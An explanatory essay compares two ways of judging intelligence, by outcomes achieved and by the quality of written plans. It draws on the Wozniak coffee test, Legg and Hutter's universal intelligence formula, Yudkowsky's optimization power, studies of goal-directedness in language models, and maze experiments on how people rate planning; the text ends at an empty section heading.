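# Describing a plan and carrying it out as measures of intelligence

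## Two ways of judging intelligence, and the terms needed

People judge the intelligence of a person, an animal or a machine by the goals it achieves in the world or by the plans it can work out and put into words, whether or not anyone acts on them. The choice between these standards now matters in practice because computer programs write detailed plans for tasks they have no means of performing.

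The two standards can lead to different judgments. Suppose two candidates arrive at a house that neither has visited. One, the writer, looks round the kitchen and writes out the steps for making a cup of coffee there, from filling the machine's tank to taking away the cup. The steps contain no errors, and a competent person who followed them would end up with coffee. The other, the maker, opens a few cupboards, tries a button, mops up some water and brings out a good cup of coffee without writing anything. Afterwards the maker cannot explain how, and gets the order of the steps wrong when pressed.

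An outcome measure scores the results that an agent brings about, so by that measure the maker, who produced the only cup of coffee in the house, showed more intelligence. A plan measure scores the plan, whatever comes of it, so by that measure the writer did. The maker may have been lucky, though, and someone who cares about outcomes would want to watch the maker in twenty other kitchens before concluding much. Someone also has to judge the writer's plan, and the surest way to check the steps is to have somebody follow them, which means relying on outcomes again. An examiner who knows the kitchen well could judge the plan by reading it, but that examiner's confidence would still depend on what happened when somebody made coffee earlier.

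### The terms, in the kitchen

An agent is anything that receives observations and produces actions. Its environment is everything its actions affect and its observations come from. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey of ways to test machines, describes their exchange as a cycle in which the agent acts, receives an observation (and, in this version, a reward), and chooses its next action based on everything so far. The maker's observations include the sight of a cupboard and the heat of a cup, the actions are reaching, turning and pouring, and the environment includes the machine, the mugs and the householder. The writer is also an agent, but the writer's actions are marks on paper, which change nothing in the kitchen until someone reads them.

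A goal is the situation an agent's actions are meant to bring about, here a cup of coffee that the householder likes. A plan is a representation of actions meant to lead from a situation to a goal. It can be on a recipe card, in a computer file or in somebody's head. An imagined plan is one that an agent works out in thought or words but does not carry out.

Execution means carrying out actions in the environment until the agent reaches the goal or fails to. The executor is whoever or whatever carries out the actions, and need not be the plan's author. If the householder makes a cup of coffee by following the writer's plan, the householder is the executor, but the writer contributed to the result. Whether an outcome measure should give the writer any credit depends on whether the agent is defined as the writer alone or as the writer and the householder together.

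The maker must have had a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations, but may not have had a plan. A policy can be a trained habit with no representation of future steps, and an agent can follow one without being able to state it.

An open-loop executor follows a sequence fixed in advance, while a closed-loop executor corrects each step by what it observes. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of household tests for robots, includes a task that shows the difference. The robot has to press the button on a coffee machine, then press it again once the cup holds the required amount, while the lighting shifts or a brief flash changes how the button looks. An open-loop executor might press, wait twenty-five seconds and press again, which works as long as the machine pours at the expected rate and nobody has touched the cup. A closed-loop executor watches the coffee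 rise and presses again when it reaches the required amount. The writer of the plan can include the words "stop when the cup is nearly full", but the executor still has to watch the cup.

The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes a robot arm built for this kind of closed-loop work. The arm takes a spoken instruction, searches the drawers for a mug, mixes coffee and water, and adjusts if someone bumps the mug. Older robots, which run through pre-programmed movements, work much better on production lines than in kitchens.

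### Programs that write plans and programs that move robots

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given some words, it estimates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. A model that has learned from enough writing can produce the writer's page on request. On its own, it outputs only text. It is a hypothetical planner as long as it only produces plans for situations people describe to it and does not carry them out.

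Engineers can connect the model to tools by writing software that reads its output, runs certain phrases as commands, and adds the results to the text the model receives next. A prompt in *LookPlanGraph* (2025), a paper on instructing household robots, gives a simple example. It lists a few permitted actions, including going to a place, picking up an object, putting it inside another and switching a device on or off. The model must answer with one action at a time. In the worked example, the task is to make coffee for a man named Tom and leave it in his room. After the model gives the command to pick up a cup, a line of text confirms that the cup has left the table. This completes a cycle of action and observation, but the model's answer only names an action from the list and doesn't specify where the fingers should go.

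*Being-0* (2025), a system for a humanoid robot, divides planning and execution between components. One model looks at the scene and names the next subtask in words, such as putting the cup on the coffee machine, and a library of separate skills moves the body. Because the planner and the executor are different pieces of software in one machine, an observer who treats the whole robot as the agent will score it differently from one who looks only at the planner.

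A vision-language-action model narrows that division. It turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, so the step from "pick up the cup" to the motion of an arm happens within the trained model rather than in a hand-built library. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a general-purpose robot model that the company trained to follow commands in ordinary language across a wide range of manual tasks. Such a model may or may not produce a plan that a person could read.

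### Where the question comes up

Many definitions of machine intelligence are outcome measures, though they aren't called that. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system whose abilities range across many domains, as a person's do. It cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who defines intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources. Legg and Hutter likewise define intelligence by how well an agent performs across a wide range of environments. By such definitions, someone who has only written a plan has shown very little intelligence, unless writing was the goal.

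Much actual testing, however, takes place in text. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden machine by typing. Legg and Hutter list others, including tests built from the puzzles in human IQ examinations, and they object to those in which the material stays the same whatever the agent does. They argue that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", since an agent has to choose actions that may change what it faces next. Someone who prefers the plan measure can reply that a good plan involves foreseeing those changes, and that a written answer can show this foresight.

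Some test designers have used both ways of judging intelligence. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) proposes seven scenarios for measuring progress. In one, the system attends a real high school class through a virtual world made of symbols. It does not have to process video, recognise speech or keep its balance, and human staff may do some of that work for it. It is judged on its academic progress and its understanding of the people in the room. In another scenario, a robot starts on a doorstep and has to make coffee.

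Some contributors to online forums ask whether a general AI must be able to do everything a competent adult does, if given limbs and senses. An adult planning dinner considers the petrol needed to reach the shop, buys the ingredients, drives home and cooks. Planning and doing are so mixed in this errand that it is hard to say which one makes the adult competent. Other contributors define general AI by thinking, planning, learning and solving problems as reliably as people do, and leave out bodily skill. They still expect such a system to automate all human labour, which would require some means of carrying out the physical work.

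### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made the prediction that other people turned into the coffee test, though popular accounts usually credit the test itself to him. Both MIRI and Adams and colleagues trace the prediction to "Three Minutes with Steve Wozniak", an interview that *PC World* ran on 19 July 2007. Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), published four days later, quotes the interview at length and attributes it to the Brazilian magazine *IDG Now*.

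When Wozniak was asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, he answered that it was, very slowly, but that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". He reasoned that a person spends ten or twenty years learning what the job requires, and that a machine would have to go through the same learning. His list of what the robot must do includes going the wrong way in the house and turning back, and working out which object might be the coffee machine, steps that few people would think to put in a written plan. The blog's author objected that a task can be complicated without a machine having to learn it, since programmers can do the learning and build in the result, as they did with the chess computer Deep Blue.

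The test came out of a workshop on AGI at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account by a participant who proposed the scenario, calls it the Wozniak Test. Adams and colleagues later printed the scenario almost unchanged. A robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or apartment. It must ring or knock, explain why it is there and wait to be invited in. Then it has to find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, and must do so for some of the job, but nobody may help it physically.

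The proposers deliberately chose an ordinary chore, one that most ten-year-olds can manage after a little practice. Yet in an unfamiliar house nobody has set the task up in advance, so the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. Engineers could load it with a database of every coffee machine on the market, but they could hardly script the hand movements for every worktop and jar. According to the Foresight Institute's account, anyone who merely wanted coffee from a robot would build a coffeemaker into it, so the only affordable way to pass is to make a machine that can learn household chores in general.

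A shorter version, which MIRI attributes to Goertzel and colleagues, omits the doorstep and requires the robot to enter an average American house and figure out how to make coffee. Assembly Magazine reported that Wozniak challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup.

In every version of the test, the result that counts is coffee. The writer, who leaves a correct written plan on the table, fails. The maker does better but might not pass the full test, because the rules require the candidate to talk its way in and find out how the householder takes their coffee. The test therefore measures an outcome that takes some language to reach, but it gives no marks for language alone.

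### Three questions that people run together

People arguing over the writer and the maker often mix up the questions of what intelligence is, what counts as good evidence of it, and what makes a system useful or dangerous. Answering one doesn't commit a person to an answer to the others.

Evidence of intelligence can be different from intelligence itself, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection without being the infection. One person might define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but accept a well-made plan as evidence of it, because people who plan well tend to get things done. Another might define intelligence as a matter of thought but regard the cup of coffee as the best available sign that someone thought. The first person uses a plan measure and the second an outcome measure, although their definitions would suggest the reverse.

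How strongly a performance indicates intelligence also depends on what produced it. Legg and Hutter point out that an IQ score is meaningful for humans because no human is merely a collection of special routines for answering IQ questions. A computer program could be exactly that, and score respectably while being nearly useless at anything else. MIRI quotes AI pioneers who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Machines later beat the best players without showing comparable ability elsewhere. The early researchers had treated chess as evidence of general intelligence because they could think of no other way to play it well. The argument for the coffee test relies on the same reasoning, so it is only as strong as the claim that no narrow program could pass the test.

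The third question concerns consequences, such as usefulness and danger, which can vary independently of intelligence. A coffee machine with a timer is useful, but nobody credits it with intelligence. A clumsy robot carrying boiling water is dangerous for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence. A sound written plan for burgling the house is dangerous if it reaches someone willing to carry it out and harmless if it stays in a locked drawer, but writing it took the same intelligence either way. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test", under which a machine shows human-level intelligence if it could do the jobs that people do for pay. Adams and colleagues regard the coffee test as a special case of it. Nilsson's test treats economic usefulness as a mark of intelligence. The two may well go together, but that needs an argument, even though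 an employer deciding whether to buy the machine only has to know whether it is useful.

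## Intelligence as achieving goals in the world

A general measure of intelligence has to cover goals and environments that nobody has listed in advance. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition as a formula.

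### Universal intelligence

The formula gives each agent a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π (pi) is the agent's policy, which here gives each possible next action a probability. μ (mu) is an environment. Given the history so far, μ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, where a reward is a number that measures how good the agent's current situation is. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over all the ways their interaction might go. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

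K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a particular general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment ten bits more complex than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. Σ is the sum of the weighted rewards over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

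Because there are infinitely many such environments, they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests depend on the same principle. Examiners expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated rule also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that favours simple explanations will tend to do well in the environments that carry the most weight.

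Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It does extremely well at chess, but chess carries little weight in the measure and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation, follows the table nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random.

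In Legg and Hutter's measure, planning counts only through the reward it brings. In one of their examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two rewards climbs and scores higher. An agent that climbed out of habit would get the same score as the one that looked ahead.

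AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K(μ) in every case. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition that practical tests might approximate.

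### Two agents in three environments

Suppose there are only three environments: a guessing game, a maze and a simulated kitchen. A quick agent works out the guessing game almost at once but rarely escapes the maze or makes coffee in the kitchen. A patient agent gets many early guesses wrong because it explores, but does well in the maze and the kitchen. The example is invented, and real environments would need much longer programs.

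| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Quick agent's expected reward | Patient agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The quick agent's score is 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/16, or 0.2625. The patient agent's score is 0.4/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.8/16, or 0.25. The quick agent is therefore slightly more intelligent by this measure.

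If a different reference machine needs 3 bits instead of 2 to describe the guessing game, the game's weight falls to 1/8, and the quick agent's score drops to 0.15 and the patient agent's to 0.2. This reverses the ranking, though both agents behave exactly as before.

### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that can start from a single outcome. It expresses how unlikely chance would be to produce a result that the agent likes as much. To calculate it, someone lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the agent's own preferences, and counts those at least as good as the one that occurred. The measure, in bits, is then:

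optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Suppose an afternoon in the kitchen could end in 4,096 equally likely ways if nobody tried to achieve anything, and the cook likes only four of them at least as much as the actual result. The result is among the best 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. A result in the better half would be one bit. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the calculation uses their probabilities instead of counting them.

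These bits do not match ordinary ideas of difficulty. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two ways of filling a file with ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two files qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce either file. In the second, the file must play as a pleasant song. Far more files qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although composing the song seems to take more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short program immediately, but that someone who could only try files at random would find it harder than the song. On this view, how impressive a feat seems to people is a separate and more complicated quantity.

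### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call something intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering towards a preferred outcome. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers towards checkmate, each within a narrow field.

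They hold that there is essentially one good way to score predictions, which is by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky and a 20 per cent chance of a grey one. If the score were the probability itself, an honest forecast would earn 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of blue would earn 0.8, so the rule would encourage false certainty. With the logarithm, the honest forecast scores best. Other rules also do this, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether an examiner treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Since there is only one reality to check against, good predictors who start with the same information tend to agree.

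Agents can be equally good at steering toward outcomes while aiming at different ones. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and whether a pineapple pizza is a success depends on whether the person wanted one. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others without wasting resources behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which is a rule giving each outcome a value. Evidence can show that the probabilities are inaccurate, but the theorem allows any utility function. Some steering skills are still useful for any goal, just as driving lessons are useful for reaching any destination.

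The division between prediction and steering helps to show what an examiner can check in the writer's plan. The examiner can compare the plan's predictions, for instance that the left-hand button starts the water, with what the machine does. Whether the plan steers well depends on what somebody wanted. Prediction also requires some steering. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a physicist who has to design an experiment and finds halfway through that it needs stronger magnets. Similarly, a writer with an unfamiliar coffee machine may have to press a few buttons before the plan's predictions are reliable.

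### Who chooses the weights

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort universal intelligence. Changing the machine alters an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A sequence predictor makes only a limited number of extra errors as a result, but the harm to an agent can be unlimited because an early action may determine everything that follows.

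They describe an environment in which one opening action brings full reward for ever and another brings none. If that environment carries 99.9 per cent of the weight, an agent scores above 0.999 if it happens to open with the right action and below 0.001 if it opens with the wrong one, however capable it is in other environments.

A subtler construction can favour any chosen policy that a computer can carry out. The environment behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, and gives no further reward after the agent departs from it. With enough weight on that environment, even the policy "do nothing" can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, built for one reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

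Nobody has found an agreed way to rule out contrived machines, which would be the obvious reply. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. They also calculate that a machine rigged to bring a chosen policy within a thousandth of the top score can imitate an ordinary machine with only about ten extra bits. Hibbard (2008) had already proved that the measure needs some restriction on reference machines to be unbiased.

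In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested agents in many environments and averaged their rewards. Each environment was a random program in a language with only a handful of commands. They gave each program 1,000 computing steps per turn, and about 90 per cent finished within that limit. They paired each environment with a copy whose rewards were reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

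Legg and Veness acknowledged that their choice of language affected which agents scored well. A machine suited to handling lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and a very simple machine would favour small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. For anyone who wanted a complex machine, they recommended one that resembled the real world, so that each challenge would count roughly in proportion to how often it occurs in life. That would make the test more relevant, but its designers would have to decide which challenges the real world contains and how often each occurs.

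*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's universal intelligence score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary computer text. On a simple reference machine, nobody could describe a house, its kitchen and a householder with particular tastes in 100 bits, so making coffee there, as the coffee test requires, would add almost nothing to the score. A defender can answer that an agent able to learn in all the simple environments would probably learn its way around a kitchen too, but someone would have to test that prediction.

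Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, no agent is better than any other if "better" means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For every policy, some environment rewards it and punishes its rival. Any overall ranking of agents by how well they achieve goals therefore depends on how someone has chosen to weight the environments.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2026 against measuring the achievement of goals on one scale. For example, nothing about the quick agent or the patient agent determines how many mazes a guessing game is worth. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reports a related objection to using a single number for reward, which is that people want both food and sleep, and no amount of one makes up for the other. Chen also discusses a proposal to add up an agent's results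 across all environments, and objects that nobody can list every environment.

Despite these objections, robots can sometimes be ranked on a fixed set of household tasks. If one robot does better than another at every task, it ranks higher whatever positive weights the tasks are given. If the results are mixed, a buyer learns more from the separate scores than from their sum.

### Whose goal counts

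In universal intelligence, the goal is part of the environment, which issues the rewards. Legg and Hutter chose this because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or an unfamiliar machine, but almost anything that learns can respond to rewards. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they conceded that the universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. They wrote that the most accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They would not give the agent complete control of its rewards, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum.

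Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that general intelligence begins with forming or identifying problems, which a definition that takes the goal as given leaves out. Legg and Hutter's framework can accommodate part of this. An agent that will be rewarded at the end of the day for making coffee still has to decide for itself that finding the mugs is a problem worth solving. But the framework doesn't allow for an agent that decides coffee is not worth making, which may sometimes be the intelligent decision.

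A similar difficulty arises when a bored child who does not care about the result ticks boxes at random on a test of abstract patterns. An outcome measure based on the test score cannot distinguish this child from one who tried hard and failed. Chen gives other cases, such as a child who dislikes marshmallows in an experiment that uses them as the reward. When people and AI systems are compared on a puzzle game, the people may also give up some points to have more fun.

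Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent without wanting to use its intelligence, but they reply that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This is reasonable if the aim is to know what a machine will do when left alone. It is less convincing for a teacher, because a bored child may solve every puzzle tomorrow if given a good enough reason.

Yudkowsky's measure avoids the problem by using the agent's own preferences. If the child wanted to be outside within two minutes and managed it, the child steered well. But the measure requires finding out what the agent prefers, and almost any result looks like a success under suitable preferences. A string of thirty coin flips hits a one-in-a-billion target if we assume that somebody wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky therefore accepts an assumed goal only if stating it, along with how capable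 the agent is, makes the whole description of the agent's behaviour shorter, or predicts later events better, than doing without a goal.

### Ability and effort in language models

Researchers can also measure ability and effort separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with programs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares a model's actual result with the result it would get by using its full ability, and takes random action as the zero point:

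goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (full-ability result − random result)

Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, a model working to its full ability would average 17, and the model actually averages 16.5. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choices, 1.5, divided by its possible gain, 2, which is 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

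The tasks took place in a simulated world of blocks that the models controlled by typing commands. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement contained a random error, typically around a tenth of the height. The models knew that repeated measurements would improve their estimates. Everitt and colleagues set four main tasks:

- Information gathering: find the two tallest blocks and stack them.
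- Cognitive effort: given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Plan and execute: work out the same division and then build it, with a 20 per cent chance that any command turns into a random one and a 20 per cent chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the reply.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

To estimate each model's full ability, the researchers tested it separately on the component jobs, such as measuring one block or building a specified pair of towers. They recorded the errors and ran 10,000 simulations of a model that made errors of that size but used its full ability. They ran each model 30 times on each task and component job, with three, four and five blocks.

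Most models performed below their own ability, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it continued with one measurement per block and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

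Results on the plan-and-execute task show why performance and goal-directedness need separate scores. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as well during the larger task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness was lower.

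The researchers also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that the answer did not matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of the result its measuring ability should have allowed.

These scores are accurate only if a model uses its full ability on the small jobs. If it doesn't, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. They tested the models in March and April 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures are weak evidence about models in late 2026. The method is still useful because it gives different results for the bored child and the struggling child. It also shows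 that a program can have the skill a plan requires and not use it, even when carrying out the plan takes only typing.

### Luck, wealth and strength

Legg and Hutter answer the objection from luck with a game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Players who answer yes get the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the most intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

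Universal intelligence handles this case by averaging over environments. A shorter program can describe a questioner who always pays for "yes" than one who switches to murder in round thirteen, so the ordinary game counts for more in the average. Averaging also answers the worry that a single good cup of coffee might be luck, since an agent cannot rely on luck to make good coffee in every kitchen. Chen objects that a good final result does not show that the agent foresaw it, but agrees that repeated success is better evidence. People trust an investment adviser with steady returns more than one with large gains and losses.

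This reply makes the outcome measure somewhat more like the plan measure. If yes was the intelligent answer even for the player who died, then intelligence lies in choosing what is likely to work, and results are evidence of it. Yudkowsky similarly allows an examiner who knows a plan's probable consequences to score it without waiting for the result, by how unusually good its expected result is among all possible plans. The writer could then score highly even with no coffee in the house.

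Wealth is a bigger problem for this measure than luck, because it lasts. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that wealth and power let people achieve unlikely goals. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can then achieve far more than Einstein can, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not the number of bits an agent achieves in one arbitrary domain. The word "efficient" suggests accounting for the resources an agent uses, so a fair comparison would give Einstein access to the same money.

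Authority requires a different correction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review, compares outcomes with a default, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose staff bring a head of state coffee in the morning. If it would arrive nine mornings in ten anyway, getting it counts for only about 0.15 bits, however rare coffee is in the world. The correction helps less if the head of state has to order the coffee, because the order makes a difference. In that case, the head of state has to be compared with other people giving orders from the same office.

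A strong or hardy body can also be mistaken for intelligence. Chen mentions tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing temperatures and high pressures, as an example of successful adaptation with little or no intelligence. Universal intelligence helps separate the two because its agent only sends and receives symbols. Limbs and motors can therefore be treated as part of the environment, so two agents in the same environment have the same body. This keeps physical strength from counting as intelligence, though philosophers who think that intelligence requires a body would reject the separation.

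The opposite case, described by a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, is a vastly intelligent AI with sensors and electricity but no internet connection, robot arm or contact with people. It achieves nothing, so measuring it by its effects would give it no credit for intelligence. Universal intelligence could still give it a very high score, because the formula adds up what an agent would achieve in every environment on the list, including those in which its signals move an arm. A program that has only ever written plans could also score very highly, provided it would choose the right signals when those signals moved a hand towards a cup.

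## Intelligence as the quality of a plan put into words

Examiners can read the plans a program writes, even though they can't test it in every environment where its signals might cause physical actions. The argument for scoring plans is that an agent's results depend on its luck, strength and equipment as well as its thinking. An examiner can judge a written plan apart from those other factors, because the text doesn't change with the author's wealth or strength. The plan is therefore better evidence of the author's thinking, and anyone who regards intelligence as a quality of thought should score the plan rather than the results.

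A plan, like a result, depends on more than the thinking behind it. The writer may have copied the steps from the coffee machine's manual, or may have spent years writing instructions for a living. Someone who makes the coffee may have worked out the same steps but be bad at putting them on paper. Luck can also affect a plan. If the machine has two unlabelled buttons, a writer who names one at random will be right half the time. Repeated attempts in the same kitchen reduce such effects on results, and examiners can reduce them in plans by choosing an unfamiliar machine, letting candidates speak instead of write, and asking for the reason behind each step.

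So the conclusion follows only if copying, fluency and guesswork distort a plan's score less than luck and equipment distort a result. Whether they do depends on the task. Winning a lottery is almost no evidence of good thinking, and the winner's reasons for buying the ticket are much better evidence. But a mechanic's record of repairing two hundred coffee machines is better evidence than almost any written answer.

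### A maze in which the better plan loses

Psychologists use mazes to separate good planning from good results. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (2024) describes a task in which the exit is equally likely to be on any dark square, and a whole room becomes visible at once.

In a simplified version, a mouse stands in a corridor between two rooms and wants to see a treat in as few steps as possible. The treat lies on one of ten squares, two in the small room and eight in the large one. The small room's doorway is two steps away, and the large room's is three steps away in the opposite direction.

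A mouse that tries the large room first needs 3 steps if the treat is there. If not, it has to walk 3 steps back and 2 more to the small room, which makes 8. A mouse that tries the small room first needs 2 steps if the treat is there and 7 if it is not. The average numbers of steps are:

Large room first: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4

Small room first: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6

Going to the large room first is the better plan, but one time in five the treat is in the small room. The mouse with the better plan then takes 8 steps, while the other takes 2. An examiner who counts steps in only that run will rank the two mice in the wrong order. Watching enough runs would correct the mistake, but an examiner who can calculate the average number of steps for each plan can rank the mice correctly without watching any.

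### How people rate a mouse

In *Plans or Outcomes*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the intelligence of agents searching a maze for a hidden goal, and compared the ratings with two models. The outcome model scores an agent by how good its result is, while the planning model scores it by how close its moves are to those of an ideal planner.

*Attributed Intelligence* (Kryven, 2018), a doctoral thesis from the same project, shows how an ideal planner would value each direction the mouse could take. The model adds up the chances of finding the treat along the way, giving less weight to those that take more steps to reach. In one maze, where each step reduces the value by 30 per cent, going east has a value of 0.148 and going south 0.093, so a mouse that goes south has planned badly even if it finds the treat there.

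Across three experiments, people used both the outcome and the quality of planning to judge intelligence, and they gave credit for good planning even when they did not see the outcome. How much weight they put on each correlated with their score for cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer. Kryven and colleagues conclude that people judge the plan when they have enough context and mental effort to spare, and otherwise rely on the outcome.

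*Outcome or Strategy?* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper from the project, gives a clearer view of the people who judged intelligence by results. The researchers showed short films of a mouse looking for food. Some mice searched in the best order. Others took a worse route but found the food quickly because the researchers had programmed them with a correct hint about its location, which looked like luck to a viewer. In the second experiment, half of the films stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found anything.

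Thirty people recruited online rated these films from 1 to 5. Nineteen judged by strategy and eleven by outcome.

| What the mouse did | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Searched well, found the food late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Searched well, found the food early | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Searched less well, found the food early by luck | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Chose well, film stopped | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Chose badly, film stopped | 3.3 | 3.3 |

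The outcome group rated lucky mice 4.9 regardless of how they had searched, and it hardly distinguished good choices from bad ones when it had no ending to judge by. In a smaller laboratory experiment, by contrast, the twelve participants rated efficient mice almost the same whether the mice were lucky (4.7) or unlucky (4.6).

Kryven and colleagues suggest that the outcome group may have credited lucky mice with an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell. That belief could be reasonable. In the maze with two rooms, trying the small room first becomes the better plan once the chance that the treat is there exceeds 40 per cent, so a mouse that can smell the treat may have good reason to start there. Anyone who scores a plan therefore has to assume something about what the planner knew.

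The judge also has to be able to plan, because someone who cannot find a good route will have trouble recognising one. Kryven tested people both as searchers and as judges. When they searched the mazes, about half of their routes departed from the best one. The better planners gave more weight to efficiency when judging, while less skilled planners were more likely to go by the outcome.

These experiments are evidence of what people call intelligent, which may differ from what intelligence is. Viewers also worked out the mice's plans from their movements rather than from anything written, so the results support judging planning separately from success more than they support testing it in words.

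### Right for the wrong map

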